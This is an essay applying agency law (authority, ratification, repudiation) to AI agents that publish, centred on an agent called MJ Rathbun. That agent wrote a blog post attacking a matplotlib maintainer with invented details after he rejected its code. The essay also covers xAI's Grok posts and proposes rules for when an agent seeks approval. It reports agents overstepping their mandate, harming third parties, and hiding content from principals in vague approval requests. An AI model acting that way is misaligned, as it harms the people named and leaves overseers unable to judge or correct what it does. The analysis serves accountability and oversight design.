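None of these courts needed to ask what the AI had authority to say. The defendants had built the systems, and Google had also shown the results on its own services under its own name. A business that runs an AI agent on its website is in a fairly similar position. The person who set up MJ Rathbun is in a different position because they neither built a model nor put their own name on the blog.

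### When the principal has no name

Apparent authority depends on readers connecting the agent to a principal. Readers of the agent MJ Rathbun could guess that somebody was running it, but not who, so no particular person's reputation lent weight to its attack on Shambaugh. The operator had given the agent a place to publish but had not led anyone to believe that it spoke for a particular person.

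Section 2.06 of the Restatement covers undisclosed principals, whose existence the third party doesn't know of. If such a principal has notice of what the agent is doing, and that it might induce others to change their position, the principal must take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. A principal who doesn't may be liable to a person who justifiably relies on the agent's conduct and loses by it. Suppose MJ Rathbun had promised a project that the agent's operator would maintain some new code for two years, and the project had accepted the code for that reason. If the operator had read about the promise on the blog and kept quiet, the project might have a claim when the code wasn't maintained. The rule doesn't fit this case exactly, because the project would have known that someone was behind the agent.

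It would also have to find the operator. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. Such a firm could at least be named as a defendant, though nothing suggests that an anonymous hobbyist would register one.

Shambaugh's position differs from the project's because he didn't rely on anything MJ Rathbun wrote. He knew its account of his motives was wrong, and he was harmed because other people could read it. Estoppel and misrepresentation don't help someone in his position, since both compensate people for acting on a false belief.

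Defamation law does not require the victim to believe the statement. Hydrolevel never believed ASME's letter, but it recovered because its customers took the letter for the society's own view. A claim on this basis still requires an audience that reasonably believes the agent is speaking for the principal, and MJ Rathbun's readers had no basis for believing that. If the attack on Shambaugh had come from a software company's official account, a claim under section 7.08 would have been much easier to bring.

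If a human agent had written the attack, Shambaugh could have sued the author. As H2O notes, agents are always liable for their own torts, whether or not the principal is also liable. Software can't be sued, so he would need to establish the operator's liability without relying on what readers believed.

The operator could be held liable under section 7.04 by showing that the operator authorised the attack or ratified it afterwards. Another route is section 7.07, which makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope can include acts the employer never wanted, as long as the employee was doing assigned work or was otherwise under the employer's control. The operator had assigned MJ Rathbun to blog about its work, and the attack was a blog post about a rejected piece of that work. If a human employee had written the post, a court might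 well hold both the employee and the employer liable, but here the court would have to stretch the word "employee" to cover a program.

Negligence probably fits best, because it concerns what the operator did. Section 7.05 makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. H2O's example is a pizzeria that hires a driver it knows drives blindfolded. The operator gave an agent a combative soul file and the means to publish, and told it not to ask before replying to people. Even if a court refused to call the software an agent, it could still consider whether the operator was careless in setting it up this way and leaving it alone. Shambaugh would have to prove that a reasonable operator would have written the file differently or read the posts before they went up, and that doing so would have prevented this post.

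## Accepting or disowning a statement after publication

When an agent publishes a statement without authority, its principal can still accept or disown it. Accepting the statement is called ratification, and a principal who ratifies is responsible for the statement as if the agent had been authorised to make it. Anyone the statement harmed then need not show that readers believed the agent spoke for the principal.

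### What counts as acceptance

Under section 4.03 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, as the principal's agent. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Ikuta (2018) applied this limit to unlawful text messages advertising loans. The messages resulted indirectly from three payday lenders' campaigns, but AC Referral, the marketing firm that sent them, had no contract with the lenders and had never heard of them. Ikuta held that the lenders could not have ratified the messages, regardless of what they gained from them.

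The principal must also know the material facts. Another defendant, Click Media, had hired AC Referral, but nothing showed that Click Media knew the messages were unlawful. The exception is a principal who realises that it lacks the facts and goes ahead anyway. In one of the Restatement's examples, a principal approves an agent's purchase of a chandelier from an old building without inspecting it, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. A court can infer such a choice if the principal knew something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Ikuta did not consider AC Referral's use of text advertising such a warning, because it is ordinary marketing. Knowing that an agent blogs is presumably not a warning either, but an angry reply from someone named in a post probably is.

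Principals can accept a statement without saying so. Nelson (2019), in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc*, recounts a Restatement example in which a used-car dealer's salesperson, who has no authority to make public statements, defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance. An operator who reads an agent's attack on someone and replies "great post" would be in much the same position.

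Approval must be for something specific. DeMott writes in *Ratification* that open-ended consent is ineffective and that ambiguity about what the principal accepted counts against ratification. She discusses a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court held that this was not clear without further investigation of the facts. An operator's remark that "I'm happy with the blog" would likewise be poor evidence that the operator had accepted a particular post.

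Under section 4.07, a principal cannot ratify only the parts of an act it likes. Suppose the appliance company's agent sells a thousand kettles by claiming, without authority, that they use half the electricity of other kettles. If the company learns of the claim and then ratifies the sales, it also takes on the legal consequences of the claim. The rule is harder to apply to a blog post, which may not be a transaction. Still, an operator who likes a post's technical notes but not its insults would be safer taking the post down and publishing the notes separately.

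### When silence counts

DeMott explains that a principal who learns of an unauthorised act and says nothing has not consented to it by silence alone, even if the principal knows every material fact. Silence is evidence of consent when the circumstances give it that meaning. The Restatement's general test, which the Texas case *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* quotes, is whether a reasonable person would have objected to the conclusion others were going to draw.

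Past dealings are one reason to expect a principal to object if they disagree with what an agent has done. Suppose a literary agent may bring offers to a novelist but may not accept them. The agent accepts a publisher's offer anyway, and the novelist hears of it and stays silent. The first time this happens, the silence may mean only that the novelist is busy. But if the same publisher has twice gone ahead after a month's silence, and the novelist took the royalties both times, the publisher can reasonably treat a month's silence the third time as acceptance.

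Keeping the benefits of an act is another sign of consent, and it was central to Nelson's case. United Student Aid Funds owned defaulted student loans and hired Navient to service them, and Navient hired debt collectors. The owner's audits found "improper collection practices" and recommended correction, but the same collectors stayed on and the owner kept the loan payments. Nelson held that a jury could find that the owner had ratified the collectors' unlawful calls. Judge Bybee dissented, arguing that the audits showed disapproval and that asking for a problem to be corrected is the opposite of accepting it. He also pointed out that the owner could not fire the collectors itself.

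Courts vary in how much they require to find that someone ratified an unauthorised act. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a standard jury instruction, allows jurors to infer approval from conduct, and its notes say that failing to dismiss or investigate an employee may be evidence of approval. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve". The law firm Venable warns companies, in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, that an AI agent's unauthorised acts may bind them if "left unchallenged". This is prudent advice, but silence alone is weaker evidence of approval than the phrase suggests. The firm also acknowledges that American courts have not yet directly decided how these doctrines apply to AI agents.

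Leaving a defamatory statement on display may create a separate basis for liability. In *Tacket v. General Motors Corporation* (Easterbrook, 1987), a night superintendent sued over a sign that someone had painted on a factory wall and the company had left up for seven to eight months. The court predicted that Indiana would adopt a rule making property owners liable for unreasonably failing to remove defamatory material they know about. Indiana had still not done so by 2023, when the Seventh Circuit considered an attempt to use the rule against news publishers that had refused to take down articles. The attempt failed, according to the National Law Review's *7th Circuit Rejects "Novel Interpretation" of Restatement, Upholds Single Publication Rule*. The trial judge had distinguished adopting someone else's statement from failing to retract one's own. An operator who leaves an agent's libel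 online therefore resembles the factory owner only if the court treats the agent's words as someone else's, rather than treating the agent as a tool and the words as the operator's own.

### Whether MJ Rathbun's operator accepted the attack

The operator knew that the agent had linked to a blog post from the closed matplotlib request and that the response was negative. A reasonable person would have opened the link. The operator instead told the agent to "act more professional", left the post up and kept the agent running for six days. On Nelson's reasoning, a principal who notices misconduct, asks for better behaviour and carries on as before may have accepted it. The operator also had less excuse than the loan owner, because they could have switched the agent off at any time. The Shamblog suggests that the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. If so,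 the attack gave the operator something they wanted.

The car dealer, however, congratulated the salesperson, while this operator issued a rebuke. The rebuke was feeble, but an agent could hardly take it as a request for more posts of the same kind. In their account, the operator doesn't say when they first read the post, so it is unclear when they knew it contained invented details. The attack brought the operator no money and got no code accepted. Their six days of inaction could mean approval, but could equally mean embarrassment or lack of interest.

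MJ Rathbun may also not have purported to act for anyone, since it wrote under its own name and named no principal. California's standard instruction requires the agent to have purported to act on the defendant's behalf, although courts drop this requirement when an employee sues over a colleague's conduct. Section 4.03 of the Restatement is broader because it also covers someone who acted as an agent without claiming to. DeMott explains that even a principal whose existence was hidden can therefore ratify, which the previous Restatement did not allow and English law still does not. Shambaugh could argue that MJ Rathbun was running the operator's blog for the operator's purposes, but he would still have to persuade the court that software can act as an agent.

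If the operator's account is true, the evidence probably doesn't establish ratification. That would change with proof that the operator read the attack in the first day or two and left it online because they enjoyed the attention, or that they sent the agent even one admiring message.

### When approval widens future authority

A principal's reaction to one statement can affect what the agent may say next. Under comment e to section 2.02, which DeMott quotes, whether an agent has reasonably understood its principal's wishes depends partly on whether the principal knew that the agent had done similar things before and "acquiesced in them". Suppose the appliance company told its agent to post product news, and the agent began adding jokes about competitors' kettles. The marketing director reads the first three jokes and replies each time that customers love them. By the fourth, the agent has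 good reason to believe that the company wants jokes, although its written instruction still mentions only news.

That authority covers only similar posts. The director's approval of three jokes about a competitor's ugly handles doesn't authorise the agent to claim that the competitor's kettles catch fire, which is a factual allegation and could lead to a lawsuit. The director can also withdraw the permission at any time, and the agent should give one irritated message more weight than three cheerful ones.

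Comment e requires knowledge, so inattention doesn't have the same effect. If nobody at the company has opened the account for two months, the agent can't infer what the company wants from forty unchallenged jokes. Standing instructions make this problem worse because people often give them in order to be left alone. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask about replies. An agent with such a principal will hear nothing whether the principal approves, disapproves or hasn't looked, so it can't treat silence as approval.

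The agent's own reports can also create a misleading appearance of approval. If it reports "published an update about matplotlib" and the operator replies "nice", the operator has approved an update about matplotlib. They have not approved an attack on a maintainer that the report failed to mention. An agent that wants to rely on past approval should therefore record what it showed the principal and what the principal said about it. (Developers can also use approval as a training signal, which makes misleading reports more harmful.)

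Principals sometimes accept an unwanted result only to limit the damage, and Section 4.02 allows for this. In an illustration that DeMott cites, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover the money, but the agent remains liable for having lent it. Similarly, a company may honour its agent's unauthorised promise of a discount to avoid a quarrel with a customer and still be furious about the promise, so the agent should not conclude that it may offer the discount again.

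### Disowning a statement

Repudiation is a principal's clear refusal to accept an unauthorised act as its own. The Fourth Circuit's *Hodgin v. UTC Fire & Security Americas Corp., Inc* (2018) concerned two home alarm makers, UTC and Honeywell, whose retailers were accused of making illegal sales calls. UTC told people who complained that the retailer did not represent it, and passed their complaints on to the retailer. It also made the retailer's head attend a presentation on ethics, and ended the contract about eight months after the first complaint. Honeywell sent two executives to investigate its retailer, warned that the relationship was at risk and later ended it. The court held that neither manufacturer was liable for the calls. Both were slow to cut ties, but they told the retailers plainly that the conduct was unacceptable and eventually ended the relationships.

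To disown a published statement, a principal should first remove or correct it where people read it. A private message to the agent doesn't reach readers who have already seen the post. If the appliance company's agent has promoted the recalled kettle, the company should say on the same account that the post was a mistake and that people should stop using the kettle. It should also contact anyone it knows ordered one because of the post. If a statement attacks someone, the principal should contact that person directly. MJ Rathbun's apology did not mean that its operator had disowned the statement, because an agent needs authority to disown a statement on its principal's behalf, just as it does to make one.

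The principal must then change the instruction and check that the change lasts. Telling the agent "You should act more professional" left every combative line of the soul file in place. A better correction would have removed those lines and added a rule against writing about individual people.

Removing the post can conflict with keeping a record of it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account so the public could see what had happened. A principal can usually satisfy both aims by replacing the post with a dated correction and saving the original, along with the agent's instructions and logs. Deleting everything may look like a cover-up, and makes it harder for the principal to prove that the agent acted without authority.

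### xAI and the Grok posts

NDTV's *We Deeply Apologise* reports that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, wrote a series of posts that were antisemitic or glorified Hitler. On 12 July, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" in a statement on Grok's own account. According to xAI's explanation, much of which is reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on the night of 7 July restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

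xAI disowned both the posts and the instructions. The ones it blamed told Grok to "tell it like it is", not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, Dataconomy and other outlets reported. When users posted extremist material, Grok matched it. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through its instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). The two explanations are hard to reconcile, unless both the instructions and the model were at fault.

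xAI disowned the offensive posts fairly thoroughly. It deleted them, according to Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*, and apologised on the network where people had read them. It also removed the old instructions and said it would publish the new ones, which would let outsiders check at least part of the correction. But the apology was addressed generally to the "many" who had experienced the behaviour, and with the posts deleted, readers needed screenshots to see what the company was apologising for.

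Blaming the instructions is also a weak way to deny that the agent had authority. Actual authority depends on what the principal conveyed to the agent, even if the principal sent the instruction by mistake. If a company tells its agent to insult customers and later explains that it loaded the wrong file, the insults were still authorised when the agent wrote them. xAI has a better argument, that no careful reader would take "tell it like it is" as a request to praise Hitler. On that reading, the posts were outside the agent's authority even under the old instructions.

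### Publishing in the hope of acceptance

An agent that is unsure of its authority shouldn't publish first and rely on its principal to ratify the post later. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how things turn out before choosing. This can be useful to the principal, who may keep a post that proves popular. But if the post goes badly, the principal has to pay for the correction, and the person attacked in it has already been harmed.

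Rejecting a post before publication takes almost no effort, but disowning it afterwards means a public correction, perhaps an apology, and questions about why nobody was watching the agent. A principal who would have rejected the post beforehand may leave it up to avoid that trouble, so acceptance after publication is poor evidence that the agent judged its principal's wishes correctly.

Even if the principal gladly accepts a statement after publication, that does not show that the agent acted properly in publishing it. Between human parties, ratification usually releases the agent from the principal's claims, but whether the agent acted properly depends on what it had reason to believe at the time. Suppose a marketing director discovers an unauthorised joke and loves it. The company has then taken responsibility for the joke, and the agent has learned something about the director's taste.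 But the agent did not have that evidence when it published the joke, so an auditor should still count the post as a mistake.

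## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

Asking about every post would defeat the purpose of a standing instruction, but an agent that never asks leaves its principal to discover mistakes after they are public. The agent can decide whether to ask before publishing by weighing the burden of a question against the harm it is likely to prevent.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

An agent should ask before publishing when

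r × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the principal would object to the statement on reading it attentively. L is the loss if the agent publishes a statement the principal would have objected to, including the cost of correcting it. In principal review, the principal examines a proposed statement before publication, and r is the chance that this review catches such a statement. The cost of asking is c, which covers the interruption, reading time and delay. L and c must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

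The rule follows from comparing two expected losses. If the agent publishes without asking, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability that the statement is bad and L is the loss it would cause. If the agent asks, the expected loss is c + (1 − r) × p × L, where c is the burden of asking and r is the share of bad statements that review catches. Asking is better when c is less than r × p × L. If the principal approves drafts without reading them, r is close to zero and asking achieves very little.

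The table applies the rule to the four statements discussed under the matplotlib instructions. The figures are illustrative, with r set at 0.9 and c at $5 throughout.

| Statement | p | L | r × p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post about the bug fix | 0.01 | $200 | $1.80 | Publish |
| Reply to a technical question | 0.01 | $100 | $0.90 | Publish |
| Post criticising the project's policy | 0.2 | $400 | $72 | Ask |
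| Attack on a named maintainer | 0.6 | $5,000 | $2,700 | Ask |

The agent probably had authority to publish the policy post, but the rule still favours asking first. Similarly, an employee who is free to write about a dispute with a supplier may show the boss a draft first, in case the boss knows of a reason not to publish it that week.

For the attack, the result hardly depends on p. With a loss of $5,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an objection exceeds one in 900, so even an agent that was 99% sure of its operator's approval should have asked.

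The formula leaves out a third option, dropping the statement. Asking about the attack would cost $5, plus an expected $300 from cases where the operator would object but review misses the problem. There is a 40% chance that the operator wants the post, so asking beats dropping it only if a welcome attack would be worth more than about $760 to the operator. It is hard to see how it could be worth that much, so MJ Rathbun should have deleted the draft and gone back to fixing bugs.

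### Old instructions and repeated posts

The chance of an objection, p, rises as an instruction ages. With the figures above, the agent should ask about the bug-fix post once p passes about 2.8%. It might be 1% in the first week and 5% after three months without a word from the operator, which would bring r × p × L to $9. The agent should then ask whether to keep blogging, rather than whether this post is acceptable, because one answer will cover many later posts and spread the cost of asking over all of them.

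News can raise p much faster. After the kettle recall, p for the promotion was close to one, so the agent did not need to ask before cancelling it.

An agent that applies the rule to one post at a time can also miss a repeated mistake. Suppose MJ Rathbun's operator had wanted private progress notes and the agent had misread "blog" as an instruction to publish them. Every post would repeat the error. At an expected cost of $1.80 per post, a hundred posts would cost $180, and a $5 question at the start could have prevented most of that. An agent should therefore be more willing to ask about the first post of a new kind than about the twentieth.

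### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The agent has to estimate p itself, usually with the same model that wrote the draft, so any misreading behind the draft is likely to distort the estimate too. An agent that takes "Don't stand down" as a reason to attack a maintainer will probably also expect its operator to enjoy the result. It can guard against this by trying several values of p. If the decision is the same at 1% and at 60%, as it is for the attack, the exact figure doesn't matter.

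Losses are also uncertain, and a few very large ones account for much of the average. Most rude blog posts by obscure authors attract no attention, but the one about Shambaugh became international news. An agent that uses the typical loss to decide when to ask will therefore ask too rarely. Using the loss from a bad but plausible outcome would be safer.

The rule has a more serious defect when the loss falls on someone other than the principal. An anonymous operator may lose nothing when their agent insults a stranger. If L counts only the operator's losses, it is close to zero, and the agent would publish without asking. An agent should include harm to third parties in L, but this isn't enough, because p is still the chance that the *principal* would object. If the operator doesn't care about the victim, p is close to zero, and so is the product, even when the harm is large. Asking such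 an operator wouldn't protect the victim anyway, so the agent needs some limits that don't depend on the principal's answer.

### Signs an agent can check

Elon Musk's dealings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, show what can happen when speakers judge for themselves whether they need approval. In August 2018, Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." The SEC sued, alleging that the tweet was misleading. Under the settlement, Musk had to get approval before publishing anything that contained, or reasonably could contain, information material to Tesla or its shareholders.

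In February 2019, Musk tweeted without approval that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. He corrected this a few hours later, saying he had meant the annual rate Tesla would reach by the end of the year, and that he still expected about 400,000 deliveries. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. Musk replied that he hadn't needed to ask because he had considered the tweet immaterial, as it repeated published information. According to the SEC, he had not sought approval for a single tweet about Tesla since the approval requirement took effect.

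The two sides settled that dispute in April 2019 by adding a list of subjects. Musk now needed a securities lawyer's approval for posts about matters such as Tesla's finances, possible mergers, new lines of business, and production figures the company hadn't published. It is much easier to tell whether a tweet contains a new production figure than whether it is "material", and there is much less room for argument afterwards.

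An AI agent can use a similar list. Each sign below is something it can look for in a draft without estimating a probability.

| Sign | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A named or identifiable person | A paragraph on a maintainer's motives | The person may suffer harm, and the principal may not want a quarrel. |
| A factual claim that could injure someone | "Their kettles catch fire." | If the claim is false, it may be defamatory. |
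| A commitment | "We will maintain this code for two years." | The principal may have to keep it. |
| Speech in the principal's own voice | "My operator believes AI contributors deserve equal treatment." | Readers will attribute the view to the principal. |
| A new subject or audience | A coding blog takes up politics, or a reply goes to a journalist. | The instruction reveals little about what the principal wants here. |
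| A dispute | An answer to someone who has just rejected the agent's work | The other side may reply, and each reply invites another. |
| Difficulty of withdrawal | An email to 5,000 customers | A correction will not reach everyone who read the original. |

Some signs will appear in harmless posts. "Thanks to Priya for reviewing this" names a person, and a principal who had to approve every such line would soon stop reading them. So a sign should usually prompt the agent to apply the decision rule rather than ask automatically. But the agent should always ask before it makes a commitment, makes a claim that could harm someone or speaks in the principal's own voice, unless the principal has specifically authorised that kind of statement.

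The attack on Shambaugh shows five of the seven signs, while the post about the memory layout of arrays shows none. The attack named him, made damaging claims about him, turned from code to psychology, continued a dispute, and was hard to withdraw once people had begun to quote it. The agent could have found all five signs by reading its draft, without judging whether its operator liked conflict.

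### How brokers decide what needs approval

American brokerage firms already sort their public statements in this way. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* is a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which the industry regulates itself. A qualified supervisor must approve any written communication that will reach more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days, before the firm uses it. (The rule calls this supervisor a "principal", though not in the sense that agency law gives the word.)

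The requirement doesn't apply to posts in interactive online forums, or to messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. Firms can supervise these as they do ordinary letters and emails, which may mean checking them after they go out. A few kinds of communication get extra scrutiny. For example, a firm that has devised its own performance ranking for an investment fund must send the material to FINRA at least ten business days before using it, and must make any changes FINRA wants first.

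A quick reply is often no less dangerous than a considered article, which weakens the case for exempting interactive forums. MJ Rathbun's comment on the closed pull request was part of a conversation, and it included the accusation of prejudice and the link to the attack. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that the line between static and interactive content has blurred, and that a post's risk depends on things other than which kind it is. It also recognises that AI can produce communications too quickly and in too many numbers for a supervisor to approve each one easily.

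FINRA therefore proposed in July 2026 to let each firm decide which communications need approval beforehand. Firms would consider eight factors, several of which resemble the signs above, including whether the communication makes a recommendation, who it seems aimed at, how the firm distributes it and whether it compares performance. Another factor is the firm's history of problems with similar communications. An AI agent should consider its own history too. If its principal has already corrected one joke about a competitor, the agent has good reason to ask about the next. Firms that stopped approving everything in advance would have to train their staff, monitor what they publish and follow up on problems. They would remain fully responsible for the content, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

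FINRA's figures support asking more often while a speaker is new. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff reviewed 1,295 communications that firms filed under the special first-year rules, and found that 69% broke the content standards. Among the 172,898 communications that firms filed after use, the figure was 10%. Newness may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups of firms probably differ in other ways. The 69% also suggests that r can be low, because a supervisor at the firm had to approve each communication before it was filed.

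The same figures show how long review can delay a statement. In 2025, FINRA took an average of 17 business days to review material that firms filed before use, down from 40 in 2023. That is too long for a reply to a customer, though a fund's brochure can wait. Partly for this reason, FINRA proposes to let firms use their own fund rankings first and file them afterwards. About 13% of these rankings broke the standards, which FINRA considers low enough. In terms of the decision rule, it is accepting a fairly high p because it expects L to be modest and c is large. A 13% rate of objectionable posts would be unacceptable for an agent that writes about named individuals.

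### What AI developers ask of their models

Companies that train AI models also publish rules on when a model should act and when it should check. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, released in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models (operators) and end users. The constitution's standards of professional conduct include staying within what those principals have asked for and authorised. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is instructed to do, so an unrequested attack needs more justification than a requested one.

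Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask someone a question while continuing with other work, or to make choices that people can see and reverse. It thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. For an agent that blogs, the equivalent moment is just before publication. A draft harms nobody, so the agent can finish writing, send the principal a question and fix another bug while it waits. This lowers c, because only the post is delayed.

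OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more weight on settling the terms in advance. The September 2025 version requires a model that pursues goals on its own to have a clear scope of autonomy that both the model and the user understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, when it must pause for approval, and a time limit after which it should stop unless a person renews it. The instruction "Blog frequently about what you're working on" meets almost none of these conditions. It leaves open whether quarrels with maintainers are an acceptable side effect, and it has no end date.

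Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if the appliance company wants two posts a week and the only draft left needs approval, the agent should publish one post that week and report that it missed the target.

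All three documents describe intentions. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. An operator can also give the same model different instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, used a soul file that had no line about asking when in doubt.

### When the principal has said "don't ask me"

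A principal may lawfully order an agent not to ask, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and an agent that keeps asking is disobeying. In the decision rule, the order is evidence that c is higher than the agent thought. r may also be lower, because an irritated principal is likely to approve the next draft without reading it.

If c rises from $5 to $100, the policy post, at $72, no longer justifies a question, but the attack, at $2,700, still does. The operator has ruled out asking, however, so the agent has to choose between publishing and holding back. "Don't ask me" gives the agent no new evidence that the operator wants an essay about a maintainer. The sensible course is to cut whatever raised the doubt, which here means everything about Shambaugh's character, and publish the rest.

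The agent can also raise the matter without interrupting anyone. The operator regularly asked "any blog updates?", and the agent could have answered that it had published a post about the rejection and held back one about the maintainer. The operator could then have asked for the second post. The agent can also ask, when the principal first gives the instruction, whether it covers posts that criticise people by name. The question takes a few seconds to answer and can settle many later cases.

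A principal who says "don't ask me" can fairly be read as accepting the risk of an occasional bad post in matters of tone, length and technical judgement, where the worst result is mild embarrassment. Some will object that stopping to ask makes the agent timid, and will apply the same reading to every post. That reading is much less plausible for statements that could lead to a lawsuit, because few people who type four or five words to dismiss a notification are thinking about libel.

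### When nobody answers

A principal who can't be reached hasn't forbidden questions, so the agent should still ask and then decide what to do while it waits. It should usually publish nothing, because it can publish the post later but may not be able to recall it once it is out. The post may lose its value in the meantime, but that loss is limited to one post.

A principal can agree beforehand that routine drafts go out if nobody objects within a day. Without that agreement, the agent shouldn't count an unanswered question as approval.

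Sometimes staying silent causes harm. Suppose the kettle recall has just become public, nobody at the company is answering, and a customer writes to the official account that her kettle is smoking. Section 47 of the Restatement (Second) covers emergencies of this kind between human parties. If something unforeseen happens and a human agent can't practicably contact the principal, the agent is authorised to do what he or she reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal. The AI agent should tell the customer to stop using the kettle and to unplug it if she can do so safely, and it should link to the recall notice. It would have good reason to say this even if the company stood to lose nothing.

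Emergency authority extends only to what the emergency requires. It doesn't cover an explanation of what went wrong in the factory, an admission of fault or a promise of compensation, all of which can wait for the company. An insulting article about the principal usually isn't an emergency either, even though a reply may seem urgent to an agent that has just read it. If people expect an answer, the agent can write that it has passed the question on.

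Principals can make such cases rarer by naming a second person for the agent to contact. The appliance company might choose its safety manager for anything involving injury and its press office for everything else.

### What approval cannot permit

An agent that asks for and gets approval has usually done what it should, but a principal can't authorise everything. Rule 2210 forbids false or misleading statements regardless of who at the firm approved them. Until October 2026, it also barred firms from projecting investment performance to the public, with three narrow exceptions. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, explains that firms may now present projections to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, but generally not to a mass audience. A supervisor who approved a projection for a firm's public blog would also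 be violating the rule.

The same is true of the attack on Shambaugh. If the operator had read the draft and answered "post it", the agent would have had actual authority, and the operator would clearly have been responsible. The invented details would still have been false, and Shambaugh would have been no better off. A human agent would have had no duty to obey such an order, and an AI agent should refuse it too. It should tell the principal what it won't publish and why, and offer a version without the false claims.

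Some lawful statements are still wrong to publish, such as a true but humiliating account of a volunteer's divorce, written because he closed a pull request. The agent has to judge these by its developer's rules and its own judgement, and people will disagree about which statements are wrong. A principal is entitled to be blunt, unfair and unpopular in public, and an agent that refused to publish anything unkind would be putting its own taste first. It should refuse only when a statement would seriously harm someone who has no say in the matter. If the company answers on day 61 and tells the agent to leave the kettle promotion up until the remaining stock has sold, the agent should refuse.

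## Making the principal's review count

A principal's approval protects people only if the principal would notice something wrong with the post. That depends on what the approval request tells the principal and how many other requests they have to answer.

### The law's standard for consent

Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as competing with the principal. The agent must ask in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows the fact or has indicated that they don't want to know it. The consent must be for a specific act or type of act.

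Section 8.06 deals with conflicts of interest. An employee selling his own van to his employer, for example, has a reason not to mention its rust. Most requests to publish a post involve no such conflict, so the section doesn't govern them. But they share the problem that makes disclosure necessary. The agent knows what is in the draft and how it came to write it, while the principal knows only what the agent shows them. An AI agent may also lean towards getting its draft approved, because approval lets it finish the task.

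The standard is demanding when applied to posts. An agent that never checked a damaging claim should say so, since it should know that this matters. Fair dealing would rule out resending the same draft until the principal gives in. The exception for unwanted facts is also narrower than it may look. MJ Rathbun's operator told it not to ask about replies, but that doesn't suggest the operator wouldn't want to know that a reply accused somebody of prejudice.

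### A poor request and a better one

Suppose MJ Rathbun had asked its operator "OK to reply?" before commenting on the closed matplotlib request. The operator would probably have expected a technical remark and said yes. The comment was two sentences and a link, and most of the harm was in the linked post.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in office work. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and the request doesn't show that the file contains what the user said to leave out.

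If MJ Rathbun had held back both the comment and the post, it could have sent a request like this one (the date is invented):

> May I post this comment on matplotlib's closed pull request, from the MJ Rathbun account? "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." It would link to a new post on my blog, which I've attached in full. The post names Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who closed the request. On 2 February you told me to blog about my work and document my engagement on GitHub. I doubt this covers the post, because the post says he is insecure and I have no evidence of that. I could cut those parts and keep the technical argument. Once the post is public, anyone can copy it, so I may not be able to take it back. If you don't answer, I won't publish the comment or the post.

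The operator could read this message in half a minute and would know what they were agreeing to. It includes the exact text because a summary such as "a comment about the rejection" would hide the accusation. It specifies where the words will appear, under whose name and whom they mention, so the operator can see who might be upset. It gives the date of the instruction because the operator may have forgotten it or changed their mind since. Under the last sentence, an operator who doesn't reply, perhaps because they are asleep, has not approved anything.

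The message also points out the weakest part of the draft and suggests a fix. It doesn't open with a recommendation to publish, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

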